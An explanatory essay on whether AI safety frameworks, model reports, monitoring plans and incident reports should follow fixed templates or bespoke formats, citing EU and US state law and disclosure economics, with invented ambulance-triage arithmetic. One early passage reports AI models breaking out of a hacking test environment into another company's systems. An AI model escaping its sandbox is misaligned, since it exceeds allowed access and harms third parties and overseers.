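# Standardised and bespoke formats for AI safety documents and monitoring plans

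## The documents and what can be standardised in them

AI safety documents describe which harms a developer thinks its AI model or system could cause, how it tested for them, what safeguards it uses and what it will monitor after release. The developer is the company that builds the model or system; EU law uses the word "provider". Regulators, customers and outside researchers depend on these documents because most of the underlying evidence stays inside the company.

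A regulator can give every developer the same form or let each one describe its system in its own way. A shared form makes it easier to spot gaps and compare developers, but a bespoke document lets a developer cover what is specific to its system, including dangers that nobody drafting a form would have thought of.

When California's legislature passed Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, it found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient" and called for "standardized, and objective reporting". But the law's duties, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mostly name topics and leave the rest to the company. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic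 risks.

### Four documents

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. It covers the company's models in general, and the company normally writes it before a given model goes on sale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve frontier developers. In California, the largest of these companies must post their frameworks on their websites. In the EU, the main reader is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Developers who sign up to the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. They publish a summary where necessary, so the public may read a different version from the regulator.

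A model report, which developers also call a "model card" or "system card", covers one model and appears at release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes such reports as public documentation of a developer's safety testing for a newly deployed model. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, the model report should include the result. Signatories of the EU code give the AI Office their report by the time the model goes on the market, but can delay it by up to 15 business days if they file an interim version. For their most capable models, they generally send an update at least every six months.

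EU law requires a technical file for high-risk AI systems, which are mostly products with a particular use, such as sorting job applications, rather than general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the developer must draw up the file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Its readers are national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that check products against EU rules. The authorities must treat what they obtain as confidential, so the public will rarely see it. The file must include a monitoring plan, which *Article 72* makes compulsory. A useful monitoring plan states what the developer will measure after release, how often, and which results trigger which actions.

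Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong, and the developer usually writes them. The EU's draft form also has a tick-box for the organisation using the system, and in California members of the public can file reports through a confidential portal, linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. Under the EU's current AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

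*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes a recent example of such reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills when they broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the events publicly and told the AI Office.

Whether a document is written before or after the harm affects the choice of format. An incident report describes something that has happened, so whoever drafts the form can be fairly sure that every incident will have a date, a place and a type of harm. The other three documents deal with harm that may still happen, so it is much harder to know in advance which boxes they will need.

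### What a rule can fix

Standardisation sounds like a single dial, but a rule can fix several things about a document and leave the others alone.

Standardising the topics a document must cover is the least intrusive option. California's law lists ten topics for a safety framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The law does not set the order, length or wording.

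Templates can go further and standardise the fields and their order. The Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has five numbered sections. Filers enter dates as year, month and day, and choose the type of harm from eight tick-boxes, ranging from death to environmental harm. They then use an open box to give a comprehensive description of what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. An official could quickly sort a thousand of these forms by date and type of harm, but would have to read every description to learn why the systems failed.

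Definitions of measures are important but probably the hardest thing to standardise. The AI Act defines a "serious incident", so developers know broadly what they must count. But for the risk estimates in the EU code's model reports, the European Commission accepts a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. One developer may therefore answer "moderate" while another gives a percentage range for a stated sum of damage. Both have completed the item, but a reader cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

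A rule can also set the level of detail. California's incident reports need only a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The EU code requires more detail from developers, who must supply at least five random samples of test inputs and the model's outputs for each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the developer cannot pick the flattering ones, and the AI Office can ask for more.

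Documents can also be standardised in a machine-readable form. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting on AI evaluations, has a checklist item on completing a template that both people and software can read. The item also covers whether every field has an entry and, if not, whether the evaluators explain the gap. A simple script can find every blank in such files, and a blank can itself be informative, but the script can't assess whether the completed fields contain anything useful.

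Some forms specify the audience for each answer. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on top of the model. Those companies should get their items without asking, while the authorities get theirs only after the AI Office requests them.

How detailed a standard is doesn't determine whether it is legally binding. STREAM, a reporting standard for the evaluations in model reports, is a detailed checklist, but developers may ignore it. California's ten topics are loose, but a large developer who ignores them breaks the law. It therefore helps to check both how much a "standard" specifies and what happens to a developer who disregards it.

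### From template to bespoke format

These choices produce formats that range from templates to bespoke documents. A template is a form with fixed fields that every developer fills in, either by choice or because the law requires it. The *Model Documentation Form* is one example. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes another, which has fields for reporting serious incidents with the most advanced models. A bespoke document has a structure, measures and emphasis that its author chooses to suit one system. The first safety frameworks were close to bespoke, since companies wrote them before any law prescribed their contents.

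Much of what regulators have produced falls between standardised and bespoke formats. A content list is a rule that names the topics a document must cover but leaves the order, wording and measures to its author. California's rule for frameworks and the European Commission's *Annex IV* are both content lists. *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents of the technical file "as applicable" to the system in question. The *Post-market monitoring guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives developers more help with the monitoring plan, including annexes of indicators for the AI system itself, its infrastructure, its users' actions and its security.

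A mixed format has some fixed fields and some parts left to the author. For example, the EU code's model report has a long list of topics and a few strict requirements, such as the five samples. The draft incident form is also mixed, despite its title, because the part that explains the incident is free text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same combination for outside audits of AI companies. Auditors would follow a standard process and write reports with a standard structure, but they would choose their own methods and change the scope as problems emerged.

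Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Box-ticking means filling in a required item without doing the work or thinking that the item was meant to prompt. Free-form documents have a similar problem with boilerplate, which is text that could appear unchanged in many developers' documents. Boilerplate can also fill a template's open boxes, so no format prevents it.

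### What it means to surface a risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A document surfaces a real risk when someone who can act learns from it, or from preparing it, of a way this particular system could cause harm that they would not otherwise have learned of in time. A long list of imaginable harms is of little use if it omits the one that later injures people, or includes it among forty others without marking it as important.

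A document can reveal a problem in two ways. Its questions may lead the developer to look somewhere it had not looked and discover the problem, or it may require the developer to disclose a problem it already knows about. A format might do one of these well and the other badly.

Completeness is the share of requested items that a document reports. Researchers like to measure it because they can score it with only the checklist and the document. But a complete document answers the questions that the checklist's author thought of, and a developer can answer all of them without anyone learning of a new danger.

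Specificity is how far a statement applies only to the system it describes. Specific statements often accompany real findings, though a developer can also be very specific about trivia. Comparability is whether a reader can set the same item from two documents side by side, which makes it easier to spot a developer whose numbers look odd.

No choice of format can ensure that a document is accurate. The draft incident form ends with a declaration that its contents are correct to the best of the sender's knowledge, and just above it is a notice that submission "does not represent a conclusion" by anyone that the content is complete or accurate. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings, and meaningful assurance needs independent access to what companies do not publish. *Risk Reporting for Developers'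 Internal AI Model Use* (2026) favours standardised templates but warns that their value depends on regulators' capacity to assess what they receive.

### An invented example: ranking emergency calls

A worked case makes these distinctions easier to hold apart. The system and all the numbers in it are invented.

An ambulance service uses an AI system to rank the 10,000 emergency calls it takes each month by urgency. In 0.2% of calls, an average of 20 a month, the system ranks a caller who is in grave danger far too low. Staff find these mistakes when they later review what happened to the patients. The service's monitoring plan uses a template with a fixed field, "alert at 30 cases", so the developer must investigate if a month's count reaches 30.

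An alert set at 30 cases will sometimes go off even if nothing about the system changes, because chance decides which calls go wrong and the count will vary around 20. The Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare, independent events, gives the odds of each possible count. It starts from the chance of no cases, which for an average of 20 is about two in a billion. Multiplying that by 20 and dividing by 1 gives the chance of exactly one case, multiplying the result by 20 and dividing by 2 gives the chance of two, and so on. The chances climb to about 9% each for 19 and 20 cases and then fall. Counts from 0 to 29 have a combined chance of 97.8%, which leaves about 2% for 30 or more, or one false alarm in nearly four years.

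If the system gets worse and the rate of serious mistakes doubles, the average rises to 40 a month. The same calculation with 40 in place of 20 gives about a 4% chance of a count from 0 to 29, so the alert goes off in about 96% of such months.

A developer might instead write in its own words that it will "act on significant increases". If there were 33 cases in March and the developer did nothing, nobody could show that it had broken its plan, because one reader might take "significant" to mean 30 cases and another 40. That difference is large, since an alert at 40 would miss a doubled rate in almost half of all months. If a second ambulance service had the same sentence in its plan, a regulator could not tell which of the two was monitoring more closely. On this evidence, the fixed field is much better than the developer's own wording.

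But suppose instead that a software update makes the system much worse at calls through an interpreter and leaves most callers unaffected. Interpreter calls are 3% of the total, or 300 a month, and used to produce an average of 0.6 serious mistakes a month. Serious mistakes now rise tenfold, to 2% of these calls, or six a month. The other 9,700 calls still produce 19.4, so the monthly average rises only from 20 to about 25. At that average, the count reaches 30 in about one month in five. After six months there is still a one-in-four chance that the alert has never gone off, even though the developer has filled in every field truthfully. By then, about 32 more callers than usual have waited when they should not have.

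A developer who knew that interpreted calls were a weak point could have counted them separately and set an alert at three cases a month. With an average of 0.6 cases a month, the chances of zero, one and two cases are 54.9%, 32.9% and 9.9%, so the alert would go off in about 2% of months. With an average of six, those chances fall to 0.2%, 1.5% and 4.5%, and the alert would go off in about 94% of months.

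| Alert | Nothing has changed | Mistakes double for all callers | Mistakes rise tenfold for interpreted calls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more cases among all calls | 2% of months | 96% | 20% |
| 3 or more cases among interpreted calls | 2% of months | 12% | 94% |

The tailored alert is poor at detecting a general decline, and the general one is poor at detecting trouble with interpreters. A plan containing both would raise a false alarm in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years, which seems a small drawback.

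The tailored alert depends on someone thinking of interpreters. A template could include a field for results by language if its drafter had foreseen the problem. A content list can prompt the thought less directly. Annex IV, for example, covers accuracy for specific groups of people and why the chosen performance measures suit the specific system. A developer using a bespoke format can raise the matter unprompted, but only if it already suspects a weakness there.

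The tailored alert is also as precise as the template's. It has a number, a period and an action, so an inspector could check it. Free-form documents are often both tailored and vague, but a tailored document doesn't have to be vague.

A template can also require a field without fixing the value in it. A national alert threshold of 30 cases a month would not suit services of every size. A small service with 1,000 calls a month would expect two cases, and a tenfold rise in mistakes would bring that to 20, which would set off the alert in only 2% of months. A large service with 50,000 calls would expect 100 cases and have an alert practically every month. A better template would require each developer to state its own threshold, how often that threshold gives a false alarm, and how often it catches a doubled rate of mistakes. Those two percentages mean the same thing for a service of any size,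 so a regulator could compare them.

This arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and that staff find them. A single bad update over a busy weekend would break the first assumption. If reviewers notice only half of the serious under-rankings, the recorded average is 10, a true doubling brings it to 20, and the alert at 30 goes off in about 2% of months instead of 96%. A reader could not detect this problem from the monitoring plan unless the plan also had to state how reviewers look for mistakes and what share they expect to find.

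## What the law fixes and what it leaves to developers

The EU came close to requiring developers of high-risk systems to answer questions like these on a single compulsory form. The original wording of *Article 72* required the European Commission to adopt a template for monitoring plans, and a list of the elements every plan must include, by 2 February 2026. It had to do so through an implementing act, a binding measure that needs the backing of a committee of national representatives.

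### How the monitoring template became voluntary

In November 2025, less than three months before the deadline, the Commission proposed dropping the template. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the AI Act, argued that developers could then set up monitoring "tailored to their organisation". The Commission would instead publish guidance, which would not have to include a template. A month later, officials presented the change to member states' representatives. The officials' slides, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), attribute it to a "strong call by stakeholders" for flexibility.

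The slides do not identify those stakeholders. The Commission had received 718 responses in one round of consultation and 513 in another, but both rounds covered its whole programme of digital simplification. It did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". A staff paper instead set out the reasons for the amendments and the expected savings, which the Commission put at roughly €297 million to €433 million for the whole proposal. This is good evidence that many people wanted flexibility, but the Commission does not seem to have examined which kind of plan would catch more failures.

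The February deadline passed while the amendment was still under negotiation. According to Digital Policy Alert, the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and the Council's final adoption followed on 29 June. The final law brought back a template in a weaker form. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must adopt "guidance, including a template", taking account of the opinion of a board of national representatives.

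Article 72 does not specify whether developers must use this template, but recital 41 of the European Union's amending law refers to "a voluntary template" and explains that the law removes the Commission's power to impose one. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Developers of products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, may add their AI monitoring to an existing plan, and Article 72 describes them as doing so "using the template". A strict authority might read that phrase as a condition. The recital suggests it is not, so developers can probably ignore the template if their plans meet the Article's other requirements.

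Some copies of Article 72 print the new sentence and the repealed one together, so the Commission appears to owe two templates. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text from July 2026 shows additions in green and deletions in red, and the deadline of 2 February 2026 is in the deleted passage.

The remaining duties are broad. Developers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on their system's performance throughout its lifetime, in enough depth to judge whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. Their monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and follow a plan kept in the technical file. Article 72 does not require a threshold, a checking interval or a specified response, so the ambulance developer that promised to "act on significant increases" could argue that it had a valid plan. National authorities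 can demand full access to the file where they need it for their work, but developers do not have to send them every plan.

There are also no real monitoring plans to judge yet. The main high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so the voluntary template may arrive only three months before the first developers need it. The monitoring duty formally took effect in August 2026, but according to the Commission's slides, such duties have no practical effect until the rule that classifies systems as high-risk applies, because no system counts as high-risk before then.

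The Commission has supported forms for other documents. The Act had already promised smaller companies a simplified form for the technical file, and the same proposal extended it to mid-sized companies. Companies that choose this simpler route must use the form. The Commission also planned a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), published two months before the proposal, presented the Commission's incident form as a way to detect risks early.

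### Three documents for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models deal with two EU forms and one content list. The Model Documentation Form mostly covers facts that exist for any model, such as its size, the kinds of input it accepts, and the computing power and energy used to train it. Fixed fields leave out little of this information, but filling them in is unlikely to uncover an unexpected danger. The form is part of the EU's voluntary code, so a developer that has not signed the code can record the information the Act requires in its own layout.

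The AI Act is stricter about the summary of training data. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish one using a template from the AI Office, which the Commission released in July 2025. Developers must describe their main sources of data and list the web domains from which they took the most content, which for a large company means the top 10% by volume. The summary is mainly for people with a legal interest in the data, such as copyright holders, although a safety researcher could also learn something from it. Under the Act's recitals, the AI Office checks that developers have met the duty but does not go through the data work by work for copyright problems, so even with a compulsory template, official scrutiny is mostly a check for completeness.

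Most of the safety information is in the third document, the code's model report for the most capable models. Developers must explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and how they decided to go ahead. The code sets the question about conditions but leaves the content of the answer to the developer. If the ambulance service's developer had to answer it, it might write that its safety case assumes few callers use an interpreter. It might also not think of interpreters, but the question would at least prompt it to look for weak points in its own argument.

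The code has no form for the model report, and the AI Office does not appear to have issued one since. It does have a form for serious incidents involving the same models. So EU officials have standardised in some detail how developers report basic facts and past events, but mostly let them choose how to present their judgements about future harm.

The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to give the code "general validity", which would have extended it beyond the companies that signed. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must do so another way. The AI Office supervises both groups, so its staff may have to compare a report that follows the code with one that follows a company's own outline.

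### Three state laws with a similar content list

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but Illinois, California and New York have passed closely related ones. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that all three laws cover only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

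These laws let developers choose most of the wording in their documents, but they fix which harms count. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the kinds in the Illinois law as help with weapons, autonomous attacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. This focuses the documents on the worst cases. But a model could kill more than 50 people by giving dangerous medical advice to thousands of patients, one at a time, and its developer would not have to mention the problem in a framework.

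California's SB 53 requires two main documents, a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model. Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework, review it every year and follow it. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports too, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Their reports need only give details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, so a complete report could omit any mention of danger. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators.

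A developer can put all this in a system card, which the large companies were already publishing. That keeps costs low, but the required items can be anywhere in a long document, and two companies may put them in different places. Developers can also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Large developers send Cal OES summaries of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

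No official has to approve a framework or report before publication. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the attorney general can seek penalties. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

**New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its framework rules are similar to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) treats the Act's incident reporting and new oversight office as New York's main contributions. The legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that, according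 to the NYU Stern Center, industry heavily influenced.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The auditors will check whether each developer complies with its own framework.

That makes the wording of the framework more important. An auditor could show that the ambulance developer had ignored an alert set at 30 cases, but would struggle to show that it had broken a vaguer promise. Audits of this kind are therefore harder on companies that make precise commitments, and a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that discretionary language in existing frameworks already limits what regulators can verify. An auditor with access to staff and records may still come across a danger that the framework omits, but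 that access would have the same benefit under any format.

| Document | What is fixed | What is free | Who receives it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU monitoring plan | Its existence, its broad purpose and its place in the technical file | Measures, thresholds and layout | Authorities, if they ask | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Fields and the audience for each | Whether to use the form | AI Office and national authorities on request; companies building on the model | AI Office |
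| EU training-data summary | A compulsory template | Wording of the descriptions | The public | AI Office |
| EU model report | Topics and a few minimums | Measures of risk, structure and emphasis | AI Office | AI Office |
| California framework and transparency report | Topics, timing and which harms count | Measures, level of detail and layout | The public, with redactions to frameworks | No routine check; the attorney general can sue |
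| New York framework | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | The public | State oversight office |
| Illinois framework | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | The public | Independent auditors from 2028, against the company's own framework |

### The case for flexibility

Supporters of flexible rules often point to the speed of AI development. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey argues that governments should begin by making developers disclose what they do, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. This is a strong argument against writing particular tests or thresholds into law, since a test that was hard for models last year may be easy for them now. It is a weaker argument against fixed questions, because a form that asks for a developer's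 alert threshold and false alarm rate would not need rewriting for each new model.

Companies also know more about their systems than regulators do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains how SB 53 applies it. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies gain powers to check the developers' claims. The Carnegie report's main concern is that legislators may entrench policies that do not work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure is meant to produce the evidence they need to act sensibly later.

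Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. That choice also affects their argument, because legislators will learn less from disclosures they cannot compare. A few common measures would make the disclosures more useful without dictating how companies manage the risks.

Many companies also want a different kind of uniformity, with similar rules in every state. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that industry lobbyists had urged state lawmakers to create a "de facto" national standard by passing similar laws. OpenAI went further in June 2026, proposing that Congress write the three states' approach into federal law and then override state rules, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal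 framework* also calls for institutions that can "update standards over time".

If every state has the same content list, a company can write one framework and use it everywhere. Crowell & Moring describe a voluntary framework designed to match all three state laws. A common form would mainly help regulators and researchers, who could then compare companies more easily. A company can therefore consistently support uniform state laws while opposing a common form.

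### The case for common standards

American critics of SB 53 mostly want minimum standards and independent checks, and focus less on a common format. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a developer could comply by publishing a framework in which it admits to doing "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A developer could also drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. SB 53 requires it to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but no official has to approve that justification.

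The group's 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require every published framework to meet minimum standards of adequacy. Independent assurance would show whether companies met them, and the government would get a confidential view of models that companies use only internally. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" when serious risks call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

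A template alone would not meet these demands, since a developer can fill in the threshold field with a useless threshold. Minimum standards don't strictly need a template, because a regulator could apply them to a free-form document if it contained something testable, such as a numerical threshold.

The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to American securities law, since Illinois requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. Investors get some free-form descriptions of risk, but they can also compare one firm's debts with another's because company accounts follow shared accounting rules. The state AI laws are weaker here, because safety frameworks contain plenty of description but very few figures that mean the same thing from one company to the next.

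EU legislators wanted to keep a voluntary template to give developers clarity about how to comply, which is probably most useful to small companies without a compliance department. If most developers adopt the template, authorities will be able to compare many of the plans without having forced anyone to use it. However, a developer that knows its monitoring is weak can write a bespoke plan to avoid questions it would rather not answer. Authorities could treat a bespoke plan as a warning sign, but some developers will have good reasons to write one, and authorities may be unable to tell the two groups apart.

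## Theory: what a required answer can reveal

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what to infer from a missing answer, mostly using models of sellers and buyers rather than developers and regulators. The seller knows something the buyer wants to know and can withhold it. Economists use the models to work out what a sensible buyer should conclude from the silence, and some of the models also cover what happens when a rule requires an answer.

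### When silence counts as an admission

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can be silent or vague but cannot lie, because buyers will check the contents later. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have earned more by promising "at least three". If the label promises at least six, buyers should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Vagueness gains the seller nothing, so the seller might as well state the true number.

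In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game. An interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which of several facts to show a decision-maker. The decision-maker assumes that any missing fact is unfavourable, so the interested party does best to disclose everything.

If AI safety worked this way, the format of a document would hardly matter. Readers would assume the worst about a model report that left out biological weapons, and any developer with a reassuring result would promptly publish it. Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary when disclosure costs nothing, but he advised "extreme caution" about extending this conclusion to costly disclosure.

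Grossman also assumes that buyers know what to ask. In a footnote, he accepts that a broad legal duty to disclose seems useful when they don't, as with the many possible defects of a house. It is cheaper for the seller to mention the leaking roof than to certify that every part of the building is sound. This favours an open question, since a form listing every possible defect would be enormous. But under an open duty, sellers who fear a lawsuit over an omitted fact may disclose so much that buyers can no longer tell a good product from a bad one.

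### When the author may have nothing to report

Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which outsiders can rarely do for a company. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the earnings. One of his answers was that investors may not know whether the manager has any information.

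*Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) describes a seller who sometimes receives a private estimate of an asset's value and sometimes receives nothing. A seller with no estimate can't prove it, so a seller with bad news can keep quiet and pass for uninformed. Buyers mark down a silent seller's asset, but they don't assume the worst, because some silent sellers really have no estimate. Sellers therefore disclose good news and withhold any estimate below a certain cut-off.

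AI developers are much more like Dye's sellers than Grossman's. A developer whose report omits a danger may have tested for it and found nothing, tested and found something, or never tested.

A hypothetical example shows how much a reader can learn when a report doesn't mention a problem. Suppose 100 developers each release a model, and 20 of the models have a certain dangerous ability. A reader starts by giving each model a 20% chance of having it. In free-form reports, half of the 20 developers whose models have the ability mention it. The other ten don't, and nor do the 80 whose models lack it. Ten of the 90 reports that don't mention the ability are therefore about models that have it, so the reader should lower the chance for each of those models to about 11%.

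Now suppose that a template asks every developer about this ability, and only one in ten of those with the problem falsely answers "none". Of the 82 developers that answer "none", two have the problem, so a reader who sees that answer can lower the chance of a problem to 2.4%. Eighteen developers disclose the problem instead of ten.

All of this gain comes from developers being less willing to write a false "none" than to leave something out. If half of the developers with the problem wrote "none", ten of the 90 "none" answers would be false. The chance that a developer who answered "none" had the problem would again be 11%, so the regulator would know no more than before, even though every form was complete.

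A better question can help even if nobody becomes more honest. Suppose 30 of the 90 developers never ran a test, and six of them have the problem without knowing it. The other four developers with the problem know about it and are hiding it. If the template adds a box for "not tested" and the untested developers tick it, a reader can separate 30 developers with a 20% chance of the problem from 60 with about a 7% chance (4 in 60). The regulator then knows which 30 models to test first, although four developers are still lying.

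This relies on developers admitting that they did not test. They may be fairly likely to admit it, because a company that invented a test would have to forge the dates, samples and logs that a real one leaves. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* supports the general point that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. The box also removes a perverse incentive not to test. If developers must disclose whatever they find, a company that expects bad news may prefer not to look, and a plain "none" would conceal that choice.

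Some withholding comes to light later. According to *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988), investors can recognise it when they learn bad news from another source and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared. For example, after an incident, an AI developer might publish year-old test results to show that the danger was limited, which would also reveal that it had held those results for a year.

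### What makes a false answer costly

If writing a false "none" would keep a launch on schedule and so earn a company $10 million, and one such lie in ten is discovered, a company that cared only about money would lie unless getting caught cost more than $100 million.

Dye's 2015 paper formalises this comparison. In its model, sellers caught withholding bad news pay damages equal to some multiple of what buyers overpaid. If that multiple times the chance of detection is less than one, the damages do not change a seller's choice at given prices. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, for example, damages of nine times the overpayment would not change the choice.

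Dye finds that higher damages lead to less disclosure in a wide range of cases. Buyers expect some compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden something, so they pay more for a silent seller's asset, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the state should not have this effect, because the buyer never receives the money.

Audits raise the chance of detection, so smaller penalties can deter false answers. If auditors exposed half of all false answers instead of a tenth, the break-even penalty in the example would fall from $100 million to $20 million. The annual audits that Illinois will require could have this effect if auditors compare the company's answers with its test records. But current audits are probably too weak to catch a determined liar. Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits on four levels, and only audits at the highest level can rule out significant deception.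 In January 2026 they put the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged that the top two were not yet feasible.

Detection through whistleblowers may be cheaper, since employees know which tests a company ran. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends protecting whistleblowers and supporting outside evaluation.

Grossman also proposed warranties for claims that buyers cannot check. A seller who knows that a car is sound can cheaply promise to pay if it breaks down, so buyers should be suspicious of anyone who offers less than full cover. A developer that accepted liability for harm would be betting money on its own risk assessment. Warranties suit ordinary product faults better than the harms in safety frameworks, because Grossman's full warranty leaves the buyer no worse off after a breakdown, and no payment could do that for the victims of a catastrophe.

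Developers can also mislead readers without saying anything false, by choosing which results to include. In a variation on his main model, Milgrom lets the buyer absorb only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs ten independent safety tests, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a safer model. If the developer reports the best three, they will average about 82, although the average score is 50. Milgrom's buyers are not fooled, because they know how the salesman chose. But they learn only that the other seven scores are no higher than the lowest one reported.

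A rule that names the three tests in advance removes that choice. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) shows that limiting an author's discretion over what to disclose can make disclosures more informative, though only in certain circumstances. The EU code's requirement for random samples of test outputs works on the same principle.

### Risks that are missing from the form

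So far the form has covered the relevant danger. Suppose instead that a system has ten real risks and the form lists only six of them. Its developer discloses 90% of the listed risks and volunteers 10% of the other four, for an average total of 5.8 (5.4 plus 0.4). With a blank page, a candid developer discloses 60% of all ten, or six, and a guarded one discloses 30%, or three.

| Format | Listed risks disclosed (of 6) | Unlisted risks disclosed (of 4) | Total (of 10) |
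|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 5.4 | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Free text, candid developer | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Free text, guarded developer | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Template with an open question | 5.4 | 2.0 | 7.4 |

On these numbers, free text does better on average only if more than 93% of developers are candid. But free text from candid developers reveals six times as many unlisted risks as the template does. These may include the newest dangers, which regulators have had no chance to prepare for, so counting risks could understate their importance.

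The last row adds an open question, such as "What could go wrong that this form does not cover?" If that question leads developers to disclose half of the unlisted risks, the total rises to 7.4, which is higher than even the candid developer's total with free text.

The result depends on several of the invented figures, including how many of the ten risks the template lists, because listing a risk raises its chance of disclosure from 10% to 90%. A template that listed seven would lead to 6.6 disclosures on average, more than the candid developer makes, but one that listed only two would lead to 2.6, fewer than the guarded developer makes.

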